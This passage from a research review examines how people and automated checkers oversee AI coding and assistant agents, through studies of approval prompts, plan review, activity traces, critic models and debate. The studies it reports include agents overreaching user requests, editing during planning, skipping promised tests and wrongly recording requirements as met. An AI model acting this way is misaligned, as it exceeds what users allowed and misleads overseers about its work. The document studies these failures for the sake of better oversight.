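If the two made mistakes independently, the person would have added more. The checker missed 116 commands. Had people blocked 13.6% of those, the same share as overall, they would have caught about 16 and brought the total to roughly 90.5%:

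1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) ≈ 0.905

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the checker, or about 5%. Among the commands that the checker blocked, they blocked 137 of 937, or about 15%. If the testers' decisions were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. So the commands that got past the checker were also harder than average for people.

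The value of a second layer depends on what share of the first layer's misses it catches, and its overall catch rate can be a poor guide to that. The testers blocked 143 commands in all, more than the 116 that the checker missed, so the two layers could together have caught every dangerous command, even though one of them was very weak. In fact, the testers added almost nothing, which was close to the result if they had blocked only commands that the checker also blocked.

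Errors can overlap like this even if two reviewers never influence each other. Suppose half of all dangerous commands are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Together they catch 99% of the obvious commands and 19% of the subtle ones, or 59% overall. Each reviewer alone misses 50% of dangerous commands, so multiplying their overall miss rates would give the pair a catch rate of 75%, which is too high.

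Reviewers who look at the same evidence are particularly likely to find the same cases hard. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that the text of a command may not reveal its effect, which depends on other files in the project. The same clean-up command can delete leftovers in one project and source code in another. In one of their tests, an agent with no approver caused harm in 19.7% of tasks, and five approval systems that judged text reduced this only to between 14.8% and 18.8%. Wu and colleagues' own system, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and shows an AI approver what changed, reduced it to 6.7%. They were testing their own design, but their explanation is plausible and applies to people too, since a person who reads the same text as an automated checker will often miss the same danger.

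A person reviewing commands after an automated checker would probably do worse than 5%. Anthropic's testers reviewed every command, but this person would see only those the checker had let through. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker stops 89% of those, about one in 9,000 of the remaining commands is dangerous. The reviewer would also know that a fairly reliable machine had already approved each one. The research on rarity and complacency suggests that people would be less careful for both reasons.

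### When faults are common

People do better in experiments where they encounter more faults. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. Many of the unsafe actions were the kind Armesto and Kolb warn about, where individually permitted steps add up to something forbidden. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only invoice totals, but the agent copies the full invoice rows into an ordinary-looking file and later asks to send that file.

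Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action blocked 45% of the unsafe ones. Adding the exact details of the command raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. Volunteers blocked 76% with a fourth version, which had the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The gain from the log to the linked version could be due to chance. The larger gain, from the short description to the log, came from giving people more information, but this also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39. Refusals of harmless actions rose too, from 8% with the short description to 14% with the linked version.

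In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Of these, 11 were part of the user's request and 7 were overreach, defined as actions that went beyond the request, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

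| Experiment and form of review | Faulty actions | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Anthropic, approval of each command | 1 per session | 14% | not reported |

The table fits the research on rarity, but it can't prove that rarity is the cause, because the experiments used different people, tasks and faults. Hossain's volunteers could also see that their job was to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers had other work to do.

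### Rules that people write in advance

Yan mainly wanted to know whether people could avoid repeated prompts by deciding beforehand. The study compared three designs. In the first, 34 participants approved or refused every action. In the second, which had 44 participants, an AI model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, 35 participants each set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

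The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people helped by the AI model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is because most of the rules still left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Under the "ask" rules, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow". So participants explicitly approved about 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

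Choosing "ask" is less cautious than it looks, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes. In the simulated day, every action that involved private information was overreach. A "never" rule for that category would have blocked all of these actions without affecting anything the user had requested, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, so keeping their options open was reasonable.

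Some of this overreach may have been welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people who approved every action, 88% allowed that call. Yan counts this as a failure because nobody had asked for it. But in the group with rules, participants considered 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much protection a design gives.

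The study has some weaknesses. The day was scripted, with no real money or messages, and the three designs differed in several ways at once. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment had ended. The result was similar in the original random sample, with a gap of 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

In the group with the AI model, the model referred 10 of the 18 actions to the participants, including all 7 cases of overreach, but the participants still approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked those 10 actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the user had requested. These participants also blocked slightly less overreach than those who were asked about every action, even though overreach made up a larger share of their prompts (7 of 10, compared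 with 7 of 18). A prompt that appears only for suspicious actions may therefore not help much unless it also shows what is suspicious.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that stops less often gets more work done. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, commented on the experiment the day after it was published, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepts that constant approval prompts do not make people safe. He also notes that the checker still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

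The finding about people has better outside support than the finding about the checker. Hossain and colleagues and Yan, none of whom were testing an Anthropic product, found that participants let through 40% to 55% of the bad actions under ordinary approval, even though bad actions were common. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a different company's model as the checker and found harm in 14.8% of their test tasks, compared with 19.7% when the agent had no approver. Their tasks also included dangers that the command's text did not show, so their result does not measure the product that Anthropic ships.

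Another objection is that the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that no command there could do real damage, and people may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and a developer with a deadline has reasons to hurry that a paid tester does not. In real use, people approve well over 90% of Claude Code's prompts, though most of those are presumably harmless. It is hard to say whether higher stakes would raise or lower the 13.6%, but they would need to have a very large effect to bring it to 89%.

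The experiment's most serious limitation is that the only faults it used were "clearly dangerous" commands, which a checker can recognise from their text. Step 7 of the clinic's migration shifts the branch's appointments by five hours, but it deletes nothing and sends nothing outside the practice, so the checker would have little reason to stop it. Neither the 89% figure nor the 13.6% figure applies to mistakes like this. Only a reviewer who knew the branch, such as a manager, might catch them.

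Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the checker in this experiment. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of the checker on 10,000 ordinary commands from the company's own staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The checker's first stage, a quick filter, wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary commands and missed about 7% of the real cases. The second stage rechecks whatever the filter flagged. With both stages, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary commands but missed 17% of the real cases.

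Anthropic had to choose a threshold, as a human reviewer does, and accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. In 1,000 harmless commands, the filter alone would wrongly stop about 85 and the full checker about 4. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

### Should a checker replace the person?

For clearly dangerous commands, the case for replacing routine human approval is strong. The checker caught more than six times as many as the testers did, and it did not get worse as the session went on. Developers can also improve it for all its users at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the checker for Anthropic on deliberately hard cases. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, and Apollo tested it again, partly on cases Anthropic had never seen. The checker's overall miss rate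 fell from 12% to 7%.

Human reviewers are harder to improve. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. At an approval gate, this would mean occasionally sending reviewers fake dangerous commands. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that adding test cases of this kind did no better than having two people read each scan.

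Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment's.

The first argument against replacing human reviewers with the checker is that it misses some dangerous commands. If an agent attempts ten over a year and the checker has an 89% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%. A command that the checker wrongly allows at one company may also get through at thousands of others, whereas people's lapses vary from person to person and day to day.

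The user may also know better than the checker what they agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic's testers were working on somebody else's tasks and had less of this knowledge, so the experiment may understate what an attentive user could add. This is a reason to ask the user about particular actions and explain the concern, but not to ask about every command.

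Removing routine prompts creates a new version of Bainbridge's irony. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user, who may not have looked at the work for hours, then has to judge the commands that caused the most trouble.

Anthropic said in its earlier article that the checker is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in its August announcement it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. However, Anthropic found in its own experiment that few people review carefully when they are clicking through prompts. In October, it said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, although the published data covers only Claude Code.

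A third option, which can be missed when comparing the checker with the person, is to limit what the agent can do. Willison responded to the announcement by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Such limits make agents somewhat less convenient, since an agent that cannot reach the booking website cannot connect it to the new database. But they keep working when both the checker and the person miss something. If the clinic's agent has no permission to delete the old database, the clinic can recover the original appointment times even after everyone has approved step 7.

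## Experiments on reviewing whole plans and activity records

A permission prompt shows a reviewer one command and little about its purpose, while a plan shows all the steps together, so one careful reading might replace hundreds of approval clicks. A manager who saw all twelve of the clinic's steps might ask why step 7 treats both sites alike. Researchers have tested plan review with people booking trips, building spreadsheets and adding features to software. Most participants liked having a plan and many felt more in control, but there is little evidence that they got better at finding faults.

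### How plan modes work

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor offer a plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan before changing any files. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) describe the usual sequence in *WAYPOINT*. For example, if a developer asks for a new part of an app's screen, the agent reads the neighbouring parts, traces how data reaches them and runs commands to check the details. It then lists the files it would change and describes the changes. The developer can accept the plan, ask for changes in the chat or, in some tools, edit the text directly. The plan then serves as a longer, more exact version of the original request.

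In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel. A single agent instructed to handle both planning and editing sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning, so they replaced it with two agents, much as Drexler's pipeline separates planning from acting. The planner has no editing tools, so the user doesn't have to trust it to wait for approval.

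In most plan modes, the user approves the plan once and the agent then works alone. Some research systems keep the user involved after that. In Cocoa, the user and the agent edit the same plan, divide its steps between them and revise it as results come in. Magentic-UI, whose agent works through a web browser, lets the user edit the plan, take over the browser at any point and approve or refuse irreversible actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying museum tickets. The user can change the plan so that the agent goes to the museum's own website, and still has to approve the payment.

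Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents. Suitable plans helped the agents fix more problems, but the agents did worse with poor plans than with no plan. They also often strayed from their plans.

### Six everyday tasks

Plan approval and action approval rarely appear in the same experiment. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 people recruited online. Participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, to exchange currency, pay off a credit card, book a television repair, set alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved.

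The researchers varied two things. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it ran, while others had to take it as it was. Some approved or corrected each action during execution, while others let the assistant run by itself. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the correct result:

| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
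|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks do. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange, where the original plan left the assistant unable to make one of two transactions. Approving actions could not fix this, because the missing transaction never came up for approval. On the Japan trip, the plan was sound, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Someone reading the plan beforehand could not have caught this, because the assistant had not yet chosen an itinerary.

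Whether it is better to review a plan or a series of actions depends on where the fault arises, which the reviewer doesn't know in advance. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution brought more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. Their evidence is mostly the Japan trip, and even there more than three-quarters of the people who approved actions ended up with the wrong result.

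Editing also damaged good plans, because people sometimes changed parts that were already right. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and each of the three sound plans got worse on average. The damage was greatest in the alarm task, where the success rate was 89% to 95% among people who could not edit the plan and 75% to 82% among those who could.

### A flawed plan that looked right

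In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant's plan had two main steps. Step 1 was to log in. Step 2, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", had one part for buying the euros and another for selling the dollars, each with the correct currency and amount.

The assistant's software, however, turned each main step into only one action, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. To prevent this, a user had to split step 2 into two main steps. The tutorial had covered the plan format, but most people who could make the split still got the wrong result.

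This plan includes everything requested. The fault lies in how the software would carry it out, just as the fault in step 7 of the clinic's plan lies in how the branch enters its times. A reader can confirm that the agent has understood the request and still miss either fault. Neat numbering and complete detail make such a plan more convincing without making it more likely to work. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

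He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit, only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted the currency plan, which never worked for them. Between 3% and 21% distrusted the other two flawed plans. On average, about 13% of their answers expressed distrust for both the three flawed plans and the three sound ones, so their trust did not indicate which plans were sound.

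The researchers' strict standard for a flawed plan makes this result look somewhat worse than it was. The credit-card plan left out a step for finding the full card number, but the assistant still completed the task in 78% of unsupervised runs, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The three flawed plans were also all for tasks that people considered riskier, so the study cannot separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of high stakes, although one might have expected higher stakes to make people more suspicious.

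Taking part did not improve people's judgement of the plans or the results. It made the work more demanding and lowered their confidence.

### What developers do with plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use agents' plans at work, and six said they skimmed the plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Professionals might be expected to review plans more carefully than people in an online experiment, who have little reason to study them closely. Five of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result. One read at most a page before accepting, and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter,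 Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Some of this is sensible, because a thorough check of either the plan or the code can make up for a light check of the other. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the code because they had already seen the main ideas in the plan. The danger is a team in which the plan reviewer and the code reviewer each rely on the other to be thorough.

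Reading more slowly would not have solved every problem. Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request, but not whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction that was documented only on a page deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head", like the receptionist's knowledge of the branch.

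### Putting assumptions and tests in the plan

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an add-on for a code editor, to expose such gaps. It replaces the free-form plan with a structured document in which the agent must list what it inspected, what it could not reach, its main decisions, the alternatives it rejected and the assumptions behind the plan. For each assumption, the agent must point to evidence in the project, name an outside source, link to a later test or state what will go wrong if the assumption is false.

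Each phase of the plan ends with pass-or-fail tests. Some specify a command and its expected result. Others need human judgement, for example about how a page looks, and the agent is not allowed to mark those as passed. The reviewer can comment on any line, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test, and then send the plan back or accept it.

In this format, the clinic's plan might include the following entries, which are invented:

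> **Assumption 2.** The old database stores all appointment times in UTC.
> Evidence: settings file for the main clinic.
> Not inspected: how branch staff enter times.
> If false: branch appointments will move by four or five hours.
> Tested by: 7.1.
>
> **Test 7.1 (agent).** After the conversion, count the appointments that start outside their site's opening hours.
> Expected result: 0.

The test would expose the error, because a 9 a.m. branch appointment in winter would now start at 4 a.m. The entry for the assumption also gives the manager a specific question to ask the branch.

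But the assumption appears only if the agent identifies it. Waypoint instructs the agent to reread its draft for unstated premises, though an agent that overlooked the branch the first time may overlook it again. The agent might also cite the main clinic's settings file as sufficient evidence, and the reviewer would then see a false assumption supported by a source that seems credible. Waypoint also treats an assumption as accepted unless the reviewer rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because they feared that compulsory confirmations would become one more thing to click through.

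### Sixteen developers compare two ways of planning

Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint with 16 people who had software development experience, including a few students and researchers. Each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. The features were a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand. Each person used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. They stopped planning when they thought an agent could reliably carry out the plan by itself.

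| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Feeling of control (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Reviewers' commitments carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

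The times include waiting for the agent to revise the plan. Developers sent plans back 21 times in each condition, but they made more requests in total with Waypoint, and more of those requests concerned what the software should do and how to test it. In the ordinary plan mode, developers spent more of their effort making the plan readable. In 7 of the 32 sessions, the reviewer made no requests or comments.

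After each session, the developers answered three questions from memory about the project and their plan. Their scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. But when Felder and colleagues asked them to compare the two, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do. A test with three questions and 16 people could easily fail to detect a modest improvement, but the developers' impression is weak evidence that there was one.

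Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help. They counted a reviewer's request as a commitment if it concerned the software's behaviour, a design choice or a test, and if the accepted plan included it. Agents carried out 94% of the commitments in the Waypoint plans and 61% of those in the ordinary plans.

Six of the seven broken commitments in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final verification or working in small stages. One developer, for example, had asked the agent to finish by comparing its work with every requirement in the original request. The plan included this comparison, but the agent never made it. Waypoint did not prevent every departure from the plan either. One agent ordered a list using a method the plan had explicitly ruled out.

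Something other than better review may explain the gap. Waypoint also instructs the agent carrying out the plan to run each test and attach evidence, which the ordinary plan modes did not do in the same way. The commitments came from only 13 of the developers, and the two sets of plans contained different kinds of requests.

The study also cannot show that longer review prevented faults in the software. All 32 versions passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, and so did 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan. These tests were not very demanding. One version passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

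A developer who spends about ten more minutes therefore gets a plan with more of their own requirements in it, and perhaps an agent that follows more of them. That could be worthwhile for large or risky changes, where 14 of the 16 participants said Waypoint made them more confident. One participant said they would use the faster ordinary mode for a small bug fix.

### Reading the record of finished work

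A plan cannot show mistakes that happen later, such as choosing the wrong itinerary, but a trace of what the agent did might. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, which several of the researchers had helped to build.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In another task, the log showed three items added to a food order when the agent had added two, and the participant believed the log.

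Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary for finished work: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with its own set of questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

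People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can follow logical steps and still misread a price in one of them, and a flowchart that shows only the steps won't show the mistake.

The third study added a specification to the full trace. The specification marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

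When participants caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the plain trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the plain trace, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The difference came from two correct answers that participants had rejected when using the plain trace.

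Participants' confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. With the plain trace, they rated their confidence at 5.05 out of 7 on average when they accepted a correct answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking those participants how sure they were.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence runs from almost zero to a very large effect. The green ticks next to each requirement could plausibly explain the rise. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

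### More control, but not more understanding

Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between how people feel about a plan and what they do with it. They asked 24 people to complete one spreadsheet task with plan mode and another without it. Some built a household budget and a personal schedule, while others used data to choose a holiday and a film. The finished spreadsheets and participants' ratings of them were much alike in both conditions. Although 14 participants praised the ability to edit the plan, only 10 changed the agent's first plan, and only 2 edited its text directly.

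Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action". They argue that such features have value even when people hardly use them, because they give a sense of control and may improve the collaboration between person and agent. However, an edit button only protects people when someone uses it. Kumar and colleagues work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature.

The agent's questions drew out more of what people wanted than its plan did. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions it asked before planning. With plan mode on, 37% of their new requirements came from these answers and only 7% from reading the plan. This suggests an easy improvement for the clinic, provided the agent can recognise which questions matter. The clinic's manager might respond better to "Do both sites store times in UTC?" than to a twelve-step plan based on an assumed answer.

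In these three studies, a better-organised display made people feel more confident or more in control but hardly changed the available measures of understanding or performance, which were the developers' quiz scores, the wrong answers people caught in the traces and the contents of the finished spreadsheets. In the study by He and colleagues, by contrast, confidence was highest among people who took no part in planning or execution. People did not become reliably better at telling good work from bad in either case. Perhaps repairing a plan by hand shows people how much can go wrong, while a tidy display hides some of the difficulty, but this is only a guess because the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

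Greater willingness to approve may be reasonable. A developer who has added several tests to a plan has more reason to trust it, even without understanding the code any better. Felder and colleagues call this "justified delegation", meaning that a person approves a particular proposal because of its stated terms and evidence instead of relying on general trust in the agent. This reasoning holds if the tests are good and the agent actually runs them. The experiment could not show whether the developers' extra willingness was justified, because that would require comparing how often they approved good and bad plans, and it had no set of known bad plans.

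### Plans within the reviewer's reach

All of these experiments used fairly simple tasks, such as a flight booking that most adults can check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. Felder and colleagues chose features small enough to review in one session. None of the studies tested a plan that the reviewer lacked the skill to judge, although people increasingly give agents such work. A reviewer who cannot redo the work has to rely more on whether the plan looks reasonable, which was a poor guide even in these easier cases.

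Faults were also common. Half of the starting plans in He and colleagues' study and half of the answers in the final trace study were flawed. Current models plan much better than GPT-3.5-turbo, so their users will see bad plans less often, but research on rare targets suggests that users will then miss a larger share of the bad plans.

The Waypoint experiment may, however, understate how useful a list of assumptions can be. Such a list helps most when the reader knows something the agent does not, and none of the developers had worked on Karakeep before. The clinic's receptionist could reject "the old database stores all appointment times in UTC" in a few seconds if shown it. A better test would give people plans for their own workplace, some containing a false assumption they know enough to recognise, and count how many of the flawed plans they stop.

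## Experiments in which AI helps the human reviewer

A reviewer who lacks the skill to judge a plan might be able to do so with help from a second AI system, which could point out faults, argue against the plan or collect evidence. Researchers use the terms "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight" for using AI to help people judge work they could not check alone.

To test whether AI helps a reviewer, an experimenter has to know the right answers, which rules out problems that no human can solve. Researchers therefore create an artificial gap in knowledge between the reviewer and the AI. Some hide a text from the reviewer and show it to the AI. Others ask laypeople questions that need a lawyer or a doctor, or have a small AI model review a larger one. Each method imitates only part of the problem. For example, hiding a text creates a gap in information but not in ability, since someone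 who has not read a story may reason about it just as well as an AI that has.

### Criticism from a second model

The simplest helper is a critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to comment on faults in code written by ChatGPT. The training went as follows:

1. Paid programmers edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs, and wrote down what each bug was.
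2. AI models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The programmers rated the critiques, noting whether each one caught the planted bug and whether it complained about bugs that did not exist.
4. OpenAI trained a model to predict these ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that this model rated highly.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Planting the bugs made the ratings more reliable because the rater knew what a good critique had to mention.

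The programmers who reviewed code for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs, but also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. When programmers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, their reviews were more complete than those they wrote alone and contained fewer imaginary bugs than the model's. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone, so the programmers mostly contributed by removing false complaints.

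OpenAI also tried the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, the person who checked it found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference arose because CriticGPT's reports determined which answers people rechecked, but that selection is also useful. People examined about three minor or imaginary problems for each serious one.

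### Debate about a story the judge has not read

A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a criticism identifies a real fault. In a debate, a second system can answer it. Irving and colleagues set out the theory in 2018, assuming an ideal judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with real judges.

The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories without reading the stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, argued over three rounds, one for each answer. They could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. For comparison, other sessions used a "consultant", a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

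Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a consultant and 60% with no help. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference. When judges were wrong after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

The design depended on the quotations because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had no text beyond what the judge had, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

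### Later debate trials with human judges

Judges in real life often already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using little-known scientific and technical topics such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". The debaters in these experiments had no hidden text to quote from.

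| Trial | Judges' accuracy without help | After one consultant | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

Where the second column has two figures, they are the starting accuracies of the consultant group and the debate group.

Debate outperformed the consultant in all three trials, but the gain was smaller when judges had no verified quotations to rely on. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so a debate that left everyone unsure would have raised its score. The published percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, and a group of that size could reach 58% by chance.

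In the consultant condition, a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer often led judges away from the right one. In 140 of the COVID-19 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. By the end, only 49% of those judges still had the right answer.

Carro and colleagues also combined judges into small groups. The groups were 65% accurate when the judges' separate votes after the debate were combined, with more weight given to confident judges. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63% before the discussion and 62% after). This suggests that an organisation with several reviewers should collect their decisions separately.

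Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of another, the small open model Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. A company that replaces its human judges with a cheaper model therefore can't assume that debate will still help.

### An assistant that is usually right

Trusting the consultants in these trials was unwise because they were wrong half the time, but real assistants are right more often, so trusting them is tempting. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. For each person, the model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four questions.

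Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

Accepting every answer would have caught none of the model's mistakes, though, and catching mistakes is the purpose of review. Of the 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly, participants answered 72 (38%) correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, or 21% of the 192, participants reached the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing information together. However, they were also wrong on about 18% of the questions that the model had answered correctly.

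In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

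Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same tension on a larger scale. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 tasks, such as spotting deception or deciding whether an agent's plan was safe. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from a model, with reasons, or worked through smaller questions that the model had often already answered.

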